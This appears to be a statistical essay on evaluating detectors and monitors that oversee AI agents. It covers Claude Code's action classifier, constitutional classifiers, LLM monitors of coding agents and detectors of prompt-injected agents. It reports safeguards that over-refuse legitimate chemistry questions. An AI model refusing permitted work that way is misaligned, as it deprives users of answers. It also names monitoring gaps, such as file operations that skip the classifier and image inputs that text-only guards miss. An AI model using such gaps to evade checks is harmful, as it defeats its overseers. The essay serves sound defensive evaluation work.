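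Even the 70.3% is far above Anthropic's 17% and the interval of 8% to 30% around it. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of cases and do not regard the results as contradictory. They deliberately chose ambiguous instructions, and Anthropic had already found that most of the misses it examined involved doubtful consent.

A detection rate therefore depends on the mix of critical cases as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of clear-cut critical actions and 30% of ambiguous ones. If one critical action in ten is ambiguous, it catches 84% overall, but if half are ambiguous, it catches only 60%. Nobody has published the mix for ordinary users of Claude Code, so we can't tell which of the two evaluations is closer to their experience.

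The stress test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the 70.3% may be out of date. The gap in coverage seems to remain. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a version of Claude Code from this autumn and reports that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

### Why reviewing only the alerts hides the misses

So far the testers have known which cases were critical. In live use somebody has to find out, and people usually investigate only the alerts. In our example, reviewers who examine all 1,089 alerts find 90 critical actions. Nobody examines the 98,911 actions without an alert, so nobody finds the ten critical actions among them. Because every critical action the reviewers know of had an alert, the detection rate appears to be 100% when it is actually 90%.

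Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises whenever a test's result influences who gets the examination that shows whether the test was right.

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with its classifier in real use is open to a similar objection. The comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the classifier. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one group than in the other, these percentages would differ even if harm were equally common in both. The comparison also leaves out harm in sessions that the systems did not flag.

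Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show how large the bias can be. They use data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 then had an angiogram, the invasive test that establishes whether the disease is present, and doctors ordered it much more often after a positive scan.

| Scan result | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | No angiogram | Total |
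|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the patients who had an angiogram, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases of disease, or 97.5%. But 30% of patients with a positive scan had an angiogram, compared with only 3.5% of those with a negative scan, so the count leaves out most of the cases the scan missed.

The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, estimates the missing results separately for each group. Of the positive patients with an angiogram, 195 out of 427 had the disease (45.7%). Applied to all 1,423 positive patients, that makes about 650 cases. Of the negative patients with an angiogram, 5 out of 44 had it (11.4%), which makes about 144 cases among all 1,265. The corrected detection rate is 650 ÷ (650 + 144), or 81.9%. In general,

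detection rate = n₁a₁ ÷ (n₁a₁ + n₀a₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases with and without an alert, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of reviewed cases in each group that turn out to be critical.

The same correction reduces the scan's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 40.8%, because healthy people with negative scans were also missing from the count. The corrected detection rate is less precise, with a 95% interval of 68% to 93%, because the estimate of a₀ depends on only five patients.

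That weakness is much worse when critical cases are rare. Suppose the reviewers in our example also check 1,000 actions chosen at random from the 98,911 without an alert. They will find 0.1 misses on average. About 90% of the time they will find none, and the formula will again give a detection rate of 100%, although the true rate is 90%. If they find one, it will represent about 99 misses, and the estimate will drop to 48%. Finding no misses in 1,000 random checks does not rule out 296 missed actions, so it supports only a detection rate above about 23%. The reviewers would have to check roughly 25,600 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses.

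Reviewers can find more misses by using the detector's scores to choose which actions to check. If the detector is any good, many misses will have scored just below the threshold. Under the normal-curve model used earlier, the 5,000 highest-scoring actions without an alert would contain about eight of the ten misses. If the reviewers check 900 of those 5,000 actions and 100 of the rest, they will find about 1.4 misses on average and have an 80% chance of finding at least one.

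Because the reviewers no longer treat every action alike, they have to weight what they find. If π is the chance that they would review a given case, each critical case they find counts as 1/π cases:

detection rate = sum of 1/π over reviewed critical cases with an alert ÷ sum of 1/π over all reviewed critical cases.

Arifin and Yusof describe this method as inverse probability weighting. When π depends only on whether there was an alert, it gives the same answer as the Begg–Greenes formula. In our example the reviewers check every alert, so each of the 90 real alerts counts once. They check 900 of the 5,000 high-scoring actions, so each miss they find there counts as 5.6 misses. If they find one miss, the estimated detection rate is 94%, and if they find two, it is 89%.

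The method usually leaves out critical actions that the detector confidently scores as harmless. These are among the other 93,911 actions, of which the reviewers check only 100. The reviewers would find one of the two misses there about once in 500 attempts. That miss would count as 939 misses and lower the estimated detection rate to 9%. Otherwise, neither miss is counted. Seeded tests can help, because testers can plant many kinds of critical cases and see which ones get low scores. A second detector of a different design could also choose some of the actions to review.

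Both formulas assume that, among cases with the same alert status or score, critical cases are as likely to be reviewed as non-critical ones. Random selection guarantees this, but incident reports violate it because they cover actions people investigated after something went wrong. If reviewers mix ten reported incidents into a random sample of actions that raised no alert, the formulas will count each incident as many missed critical actions, and the estimated detection rate will be much too low.

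In the heart study, the doctors chose whom to examine, so the assumption may not hold. When Arifin and Yusof applied a method that allows this choice to depend on the disease itself, the estimated detection rate fell further, to 71.2%. The same 2,688 patients give a detection rate of 97.5%, 81.9% or 71.2%, depending on what we assume about those the doctors didn't examine.

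## How is the false-positive rate estimated, and on which cases?

Testers seldom have to invent non-critical cases, because almost all ordinary traffic is non-critical. To estimate the false-positive rate, they can run the detector on a random sample of real activity and count the alerts, as Anthropic did with its 10,000 ordinary Claude Code actions. A random sample also has the same mix of easy and difficult cases that the overseer will see.

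But real activity is unlabeled. A few of the actions are critical and nobody knows which, so testers who treat the whole sample as non-critical will count some correct alerts as false. In our example, they would count all 1,089 alerts as false and get a rate of 1.09% instead of 1%. The error is small only because most of those alerts are false. If a better detector raised 90 correct alerts and 30 false ones, the same method would give 0.12% when the true rate is 0.03%.

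Reviewing the alerts corrects this, and the reviewers don't have to look for the misses as well. If they find 999 false alerts and treat every action without an alert as non-critical, they divide by 99,910 instead of 99,900, and the result is still 1%. So when critical cases are rare, reviewing only the alerts does almost no damage to the false-positive rate, although it ruins an estimate of the detection rate. (The shortcut would work badly in the heart study, where about one in nine patients with a negative scan probably had the disease.)

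The reviewers can also be wrong. A reviewer who knows that the detector flagged an action may agree too readily that it was critical, and each false alert accepted as real lowers the measured false-positive rate. Testers can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged actions in one queue and hiding which ones were flagged.

### What the alert rate shows without labels

Even if nobody reviews anything, the share of cases that raise an alert puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Let a be that alert rate, p the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Alerts come from critical and non-critical cases, so

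a = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

The first term cannot be negative, which means that (1 − p) × f is at most a, and therefore

f ≤ a ÷ (1 − p).

In our example a is 1.089% and p is 0.1%, so the false-positive rate is at most 1.09%. Even if we knew the prevalence only roughly, say that fewer than 5% of actions were critical, we could still conclude that the false-positive rate was below 1.15%.

There is a floor as well, because the detection rate cannot exceed 100%:

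f ≥ (a − p) ÷ (1 − p).

That gives 0.99% in our example, so we can tell from the alert rate and prevalence alone that the false-positive rate is between 0.99% and 1.09%. This range is about as wide as the prevalence, here 0.1 percentage points, so it matters most for a detector that seldom alerts. With an alert rate of 0.12% and the same prevalence, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%, and only reviewing the alerts would narrow the range.

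### How much a sample with no false alerts can prove

Suppose a tester runs a detector on n independent non-critical cases and gets no alerts. The reasoning that turned 59 cases without a miss into a detection rate of at least 95% applies here too, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0, and for small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f. With 95% confidence, then,

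f ≤ 3 ÷ n, approximately.

By the rule of three, no false alerts in 300 harmless cases supports a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and none in 3,000 supports at most 0.1%. Our detector would need a rate of 0.01% per action to raise false alerts in only 1% of harmless 100-action sessions, and supporting that rate takes 30,000 cases with no false alerts.

A published interval can make a result of zero look more certain than it is. *BioFirewall* (2026) recorded how language models responded to biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to judge a benign sequence, and the 95% interval for its refusal rate on those sequences is 0.000 to 0.000. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and measures how much the result varies. If the data contain no refusals, no new sample can contain one, so the interval has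 no width however small the study was. Even if all 844 records had been benign and independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.36%.

Haiku gave one benign sequence a "refuse" verdict on the ground that it contained invalid codes. *BioFirewall* still reports the model's "hazard-driven" false-positive rate as zero, because the refusal was not based on danger. An overseer who had to review that alert might count it as a false positive.

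Zero false alerts may also mean that nothing reached the detector. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a test of guards, which are classifiers that block harmful requests to a language model. When the researchers sent the requests as images, two guards that read only text blocked none of 200 harmless requests and none of 100 harmful ones.

### Repeated cases from one session

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but false alerts often cluster within sessions, as they did with Raghav's probe. A tester therefore learns less from 10,000 actions in 100 sessions than from 10,000 actions each from a different session.

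The loss of information is easy to calculate if every session has m actions. Let v be the variance of a single action's outcome (alert or no alert) and ρ the correlation between two actions in the same session. The number of alerts in a session then has a variance of m × v from the actions themselves, plus ρ × v for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of actions. The total is m × v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], so the clustering multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets, known as the design effect. The sample is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent cases:

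effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 10,000 actions in 100 sessions of 100 actions each, the consequences are severe.

| Correlation within a session | Effective sample | Rough limit on the rate after no false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

If a sample contains no false alerts, testers can't use it to estimate how correlated false alerts are within a session, so it is safer to count sessions than actions. A hundred harmless sessions without a false alert support the claim that at most 3% of harmless sessions contain one. Testers who need a rate per action can draw one action from each of many sessions.

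### Thresholds chosen on the test sample

If testers adjust the threshold until the detector flags 1% of their sample, that 1% is a setting, not a measure of how the detector will perform on other data. For example, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two such systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

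Here the real false-positive rates were lower than the setting, but they can as easily be higher. The remedy is to set the threshold on one set of cases and measure the false-positive rate on another, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) does.

### Why the mix of cases matters

A hard negative is a non-critical case that closely resembles a critical one, such as a chemistry student's question about a toxic compound. Detectors flag hard negatives far more often than easy ones, and the overall false-positive rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

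overall rate = (share of hard negatives × their rate) + (share of easy cases × their rate).

Suppose a detector flags 20% of hard negatives and 0.1% of easy cases.

| Hard negatives among the non-critical cases | False-positive rate | Share of the false alerts that come from hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 96% |

The detector is the same in both rows. A tester could change the false-positive rate from the second row's figure to the first's by adding 40,000 easy cases to a sample of 10,000, but the number of false alerts would not fall.

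Leaving out difficult cases can lower the measured false-positive rate, just as adding easy ones can. In *BioFirewall*, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. One scoring rule counts each of these sequences as an alert, so Sonnet's false-positive rate is at least 37.6%. The other drops them from both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate could then be zero because the sequences the model was most likely to misjudge are excluded.

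The mix of ordinary and difficult harmless requests can even decide which of two detectors looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* scores each guard by the percentage of harmful requests it blocked minus the percentage of harmless ones it blocked. On text, the two text-only guards scored 87 and 80 points with ordinary harmless requests, but 22 and 71 with harmless requests chosen to be difficult. If the harmful requests were the same each time, the first guard's false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult requests and the second's was 9 points higher. The first guard would then score higher than the second only if fewer than one in eight harmless requests were difficult.

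An average also doesn't show who gets the false alerts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version aimed at chemical weapons added refusals in 0.38% of ordinary conversations. On chemistry questions from two standard tests of language models, the refusal rates were 1.50% for MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 26.05% for GPQA, which is at graduate level. For these figures to be consistent, questions like GPQA's can make up no more than about 1.5% of ordinary conversations, because a larger share would by itself push the overall increase above 0.38%. A research chemist who relied on the average would badly underestimate how often the system would refuse their questions.

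A separate false-positive rate for each kind of case is more useful than one overall rate, because anyone who knows the mix of cases in their own traffic can work out the average that applies to them.

### When no threshold is strict enough

Raising the threshold normally lowers the false-positive rate, but only until the threshold reaches the highest possible score. Many monitors built on language models, including those that Pramod and colleagues tested, score suspicion from 1 to 10. If 4% of harmless transcripts score 10, a threshold of 10 gives a false-positive rate of 4%. With any higher threshold the monitor never alerts, so no threshold gives a rate of 2%.

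The floor is therefore the share of non-critical cases that receive the top score. It tends to be higher for long transcripts, because a single message with the top score gives the whole transcript that score. If each harmless message has a 0.5% chance of scoring 10, and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless 20-message transcripts will score 10. Under the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues set, a monitor with a floor of 12% would have no usable threshold, however many harmful transcripts it detected.

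Pramod and colleagues score each message several times and take the mean, which can separate cases that would otherwise tie. A message scored 10, 9 and 10 gets 9.67 and falls below one that gets 10 every time. Averaging doesn't help when the monitor gives a harmless message a 10 every time. An operator could also send only a random half of the top-scoring cases to a person, but that would halve both the false alerts and the detection rate among those cases.

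A monitor that outputs only yes or no is the extreme case. Every alert has the same score, so the operator cannot raise the threshold.

### What fifty cases can support

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested yes-or-no monitors that read a coding agent's work and decide whether it contains a consequential decision the user should hear about, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. Every case in the main benchmark contains such a decision, so it can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a further test with 50 cases that warranted an alert and 50 that did not, for each of three kinds of task.

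In the first kind of case, the code implements a requirement that is missing from the written instructions. In the second, the code departs from its documentation in ways that the existing tests don't catch. The third uses records of real sessions between users and agents. Three language models judged every case twice, once from the raw material and once with the evidence sorted into a graph of related actions. These are the false-positive rates, first for the raw material and then for the graph.

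| Monitor | Missing requirements | Changed behaviour | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% → 22% | 52% → 58% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% → 20% | 38% → 22% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 24% → 16% | 24% → 12% | 36% → 16% |

Each percentage comes from 50 cases, so one case changes it by two percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval is 4.5% to 24.3% for the lowest rate, 12%, and 75.7% to 95.5% for the highest, 88%.

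A sample of this size is enough to show large differences. With the graph, Luna raised false alerts on 84% of the real sessions that warranted none (interval 71% to 93%), while GLM-5.3 did so on 16% (7% to 29%). Luna also had a higher detection rate on real sessions, 94% against 54%, but this may be only because it flags nearly every session. It flagged 47 of the 50 sessions that warranted an alert and 42 of the 50 that did not, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

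Most of the improvements from the graph are too small to distinguish from chance. Each monitor judged the same cases by both methods, so only the cases where its two verdicts differ can show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each of those cases would be equally likely to favour either one. Five such cases would then all favour the same method about 6% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. A change of fewer than six cases, or 12 percentage points, therefore cannot pass the usual 5% test, whatever the individual verdicts were. Only three of the nine changes are large enough. Luna's rise from 52% to 58%, the only result that went against the graph, is also too small.

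The largest change, from 18 false alerts to 8 for GLM-5.3 on real sessions, is probably genuine. If all eight remaining false alerts were among the original 18, a change this large would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. If none were, the figure would be about 8%. The graph also lowered the rate in eight of the nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence that it helps than independent results would be, because the three monitors judged the same cases.

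Fifty cases are too few to show that a monitor is good enough for ordinary traffic. A monitor that raises no false alerts in 50 cases could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. In our example, even a 1% rate meant 999 false alerts in ten days. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 independent cases.

### What Anthropic measures on production traffic

Only live use provides samples of that size. Anthropic has published rates from its production traffic for several sets of safeguards, but those rates use different denominators.

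| Safeguard | Rate | What the rate counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers (2025) | About 44% | Refusals | Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers (2025) | 0.38% | Refusals added by the classifiers | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% | Queries the system flagged | All production queries |
| Claude Fable 5 safeguards (2026) | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | All sessions |

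None of these denominators is limited to harmless cases, and the counts can include correct refusals. As derived above, the alert rate is still a good upper limit on the false-positive rate when the traffic contains few critical cases. For example, if one query in 10,000 were dangerous, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean a false-positive rate between 0.04% and 0.05%.

The prototype refused so much because Sharma and colleagues prioritized resistance to attack. An improved version lowered the rate to about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure comes from a system with a narrower list of forbidden topics and represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic describes this increase as not statistically significant. But if the same conversations went through both systems, and the classifiers could only add refusals, then the classifiers caused all 19, and the confidence interval for the increase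 is about 0.23% to 0.59%.

Later accounts changed the meaning of the 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate, although it is the increase in refusals over a model that already refused some requests. Anthropic's announcement of the newer system describes it as an increase "in refusal rates on harmless queries", and a United Nations University article gives it as "roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries". But the sample consisted of conversations of every kind, including harmful ones, and a conversation can contain many queries.

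Cunningham and colleagues change the unit when they present 0.05% of queries as a large improvement on 0.38% of conversations. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the new system judged real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each conversation held eight queries and the flags were independent, 0.05% of queries would mean about 0.4% of conversations, which is no improvement. Flags probably cluster within conversations, so the true figure per conversation would be lower.

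Cunningham and colleagues also give a fairer comparison, with their own version of the older system. It refused 0.073% of production queries, and the new system's 0.05% is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, 0.038% and 0.036%, but were less resistant to attack and used more compute. The four systems guarded different models, so even this comparison may involve different mixes of queries. The researchers report in the main text that the 0.05% comes from the month of shadow deployment, but in the appendix that all four rates come from the first week after deployment.

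A single system can also have more than one flag rate. In the new design, a probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. That is 110 times the share the system finally flags, and a report could call either share "the flag rate".

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and says they sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers check every user request. If a session had 20 requests and the safeguards triggered independently on each, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The average also includes many people who never ask about a sensitive subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% in tests that its safeguards affected. If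 the safeguards caused the whole drop, they triggered on at least 37% of those questions.

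## Why are most alerts false when critical situations are rare?

About eleven in twelve of our detector's alerts are false because harmless actions outnumber critical ones by 999 to one. Flagging even 1% of the harmless actions produces about ten false alerts for every critical action. Most tests contain a far larger share of critical cases than real traffic does, so a detector that does well in a test can still produce mostly false alerts in use.

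### Bayes' rule for alerts

As before, let p be the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Real alerts then make up p × d of all cases and false alerts (1 − p) × f, so

predictive value = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f].

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alert in a critical case into the chance that an alert comes from a critical case. For our detector, it gives 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%.

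The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of critical cases for each non-critical one. If we divide the real alerts by the false ones, we get

odds after an alert = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [d ÷ f].

The first bracket contains the odds that a case is critical before the detector checks it. The second contains the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alert is in a critical case than in a non-critical one. For our detector the ratio is 90, so an alert always multiplies the odds by 90, and the resulting odds depend on the starting odds.

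| Prevalence | Odds before an alert | Predictive value | False alerts per real alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 8.3% | 11.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.9% | 111 |

In every row, an alert is strong evidence that an action is critical. Even in the last row, it raises the chance from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. But someone who saw the detector in a balanced test and expected 99% of its alerts to be real would greatly overestimate that share in all the other rows. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

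The absence of an alert is much less informative than it looks. In our example, 99.9% of all actions are harmless, and among actions without an alert that share rises only to 99.99%.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

To find the false-positive rate needed for a predictive value v, we can rearrange the odds formula:

f = d × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v].

If 0.1% of actions are critical and a detector catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate must be about 0.01% for 90% of its alerts to be correct. That is a hundredth of our detector's rate. If critical actions were ten times rarer, the false-positive rate would have to be ten times lower, about 0.001%.

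Catching more critical actions hardly improves predictive value. If our detector caught all 100 instead of 90, its predictive value would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate while still catching 90 would raise it to 15.3%.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but it also makes the detector miss more critical actions. Under the normal-curve model used earlier, our detector reaches a predictive value of 90% only at a threshold where it catches about 37 of the 100 critical actions. To keep catching 90 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would need a d′ of about 5.0 instead of 3.6. Adding a second stage is one way to improve the detector, but even Anthropic's two stages, at the rates measured on Claude Code, would give a predictive value of only about 17% at this prevalence.

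### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem long before there were AI agents to oversee. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. The computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, giving 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

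Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alert on one harmless event in 100,000. The officer then gets about one false alert and two real ones a day, so 66% of the alerts are real. If the detector catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alerts a day, and at most 2% of the alerts would be real.

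Axelsson concluded that the limit on such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, more than its ability to recognise intrusions. He assumed that an officer would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false, which is why he asked for a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. (Even he switches denominators. He defines the "false alarm rate" as alarms divided by harmless events, but his "50% false alarm rate" is the share of alarms that are false.)

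The figure of one in 100,000 depends on counting ten records as one event. If an event were 100 records, the network would have 10,000 events a day, and one false alert a day would mean a rate of one in 10,000, even though the officer would see the same alerts. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" of the unit of analysis.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that any detector could meet the requirement. By 2000 he had compared published tests. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so that between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real, while the best systems came close to the requirement. But Axelsson suspected that one of the main tests was too easy, because the testers introduced new attacks without also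 introducing new kinds of harmless traffic. A detector tuned to the old harmless traffic would then look better at avoiding false alerts than it was.

His prevalence was also a guess. He called his probabilities "subjective" and asked for measurements to replace them. The formula is valid whatever the prevalence, but anyone who applies it to AI agents has to supply a figure, and there is little published evidence to base one on.

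### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

A quarter of a century later, tests of detectors for AI agents still contain far too many attacks to show what an overseer would experience. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in records of AI agents' work. In the test sets that also contained normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. At those rates, 94% to 99.8% of our detector's alerts would be real. The audit was not a systematic review, so they may have missed some evaluations.

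Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own experiments on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, some of which contain a successful prompt injection. One of their detectors is a simple statistical model that examines each session after it ends, using the names of the tools the agent called and features such as session length. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, then tested it on other sessions.

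The detector has an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879, which many readers would consider good. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the detection rate is calculated only from attacks and the false-positive rate only from harmless sessions, the area stays the same however rare attacks become.

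At its threshold, this detector catches 77.1% of attacks and flags 19.2% of harmless sessions. About half of the test sessions are attacks, so about 80% of its alerts in the test are real. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 1,000 sessions would produce about 15 real alerts and 188 false ones, so 7.6% of alerts would be real. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, 0.4% of alerts would be real.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in how often their alerts are right. A second detector, which reads the sequence of tool calls, has an AUROC of 0.936, only slightly higher than the first, but its predictive value at 2% prevalence is 23.8%, three times as high. At its threshold, it has a false-positive rate of 4.5% and catches fewer attacks (68.2%). AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including those of 30% or 60%, which are too high for any overseer of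 rare attacks to use.

The mix of harmless sessions matters as much as the prevalence of attacks. The first detector flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its predictive value is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% figure comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives. Attacks would have to become about three times as common to produce the same threefold improvement without a change in the mix.

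Two other detectors, which read the text of the tool calls and the tools' replies, separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly. One raised no false alerts on 825 harmless sessions, so even with a cautious upper limit on its false-positive rate, at least 77% of its alerts would be real at 2% prevalence. But Abbasi and colleagues found that each category of session in AgentDrift has its own template, and that the words alone are enough to identify the category. Both detectors did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, a different benchmark, so an overseer can learn very little from their high predictive value on AgentDrift.

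### Two image detectors with the same accuracy

Two detectors can have the same accuracy in a balanced test without being equally good, and the one that catches more may be the worse choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with detectors of AI-generated images, tested on 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 synthetic faces. It compares a single detector with the paper's own system, which combines the scores of several detectors.

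| | Single detector | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces caught | 901 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |
| Real faces wrongly flagged | 7 of 1,000 | 66 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Predictive value at 50% prevalence | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| Predictive value at 1% prevalence | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| Predictive value at 0.1% prevalence | 11.4% | 1.4% |

The accuracies are identical because the combined system catches 59 more fakes but also raises 59 more false alerts. In a stream of 100,000 images, 1% of them synthetic, it would still catch 59 more fakes but raise about 5,800 more false alerts.

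Low prevalence reverses the two systems' ranking on F1, a popular summary score that is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the predictive value. The combined system scores slightly higher in the balanced test, 0.948 to 0.944, but at 1% prevalence the single detector scores much higher, about 0.69 to 0.23. With fixed thresholds, the ranking by predictive value is the same at any prevalence. The odds formula multiplies the same starting odds by each detector's likelihood ratio, so the detector with the higher ratio always has the higher predictive value. The single detector's advantage was already visible in the balanced test, where it raised 7 false alerts and the combined system raised 66.

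The 56.5% is a rough estimate because it depends on only seven false alerts. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.3% to 1.4%, so at 1% prevalence the predictive value could be anywhere from 39% to 76%, even if the detection rate is exact. Singh and colleagues also found that the real and synthetic faces had been compressed differently, so the detectors may have partly recognised the compression. On a second set of 80 screenshots, the researchers could not show that any detector did better than chance.

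### Estimating the prevalence from the alerts

All these calculations need a prevalence, and an operator seldom knows it. In principle the alert rate a reveals it. Solving the earlier equation, a = p × d + (1 − p) × f, for p gives

p = (a − f) ÷ (d − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In our example, a is 1.089%, and the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct.

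When critical cases are rare, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the result.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. The detection rate matters much less. If we wrongly assumed that it was 80%, the estimate would be 0.11%.

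Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the uncertainty that explains the difference. If the tester measures a on n cases, d on m critical cases and f on r non-critical cases, then

variance of the estimate ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + p² × d(1 − d)/m + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/r] ÷ (d − f)².

When the share of critical cases, p, is small, the uncertainty about the detection rate is multiplied by p², which is tiny, and the uncertainty about the false-positive rate by (1 − p)², which is nearly one.

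The worked example concerns HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Corrected for these error rates, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate depends heavily on that one false positive. It would have been 5.7% with no false positives and about −1% with two.

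Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. This avoids an impossible number, but a reader who sees only the zero could mistake a lack of information for evidence that there were no cases.

More data would solve the problem in theory. In our example, estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, an error as large as the prevalence, would take about 38,000 independent harmless actions. Reducing the error to a tenth of that would take about 3.8 million.

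Reviewing the alerts is a better way to estimate prevalence. If reviewers find 90 real alerts among 100,000 actions and the detection rate is 90%, about 100 of the actions were critical. This calculation doesn't need the false-positive rate, because the reviewers have already removed the false alerts. It does depend on the detection rate, but a moderate error in that rate causes only a moderate error in the estimated prevalence.

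### Do the two rates stay the same when the prevalence changes?

So far we have changed the prevalence and held the detection rate and the false-positive rate fixed. This is correct if real traffic is like the test set with most of the critical cases removed at random. Epidemiologists make a similar assumption when they correct their estimates. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, describes the Rogan–Gladen estimator as unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". With AI agents, the assumption can fail in at least three ways.

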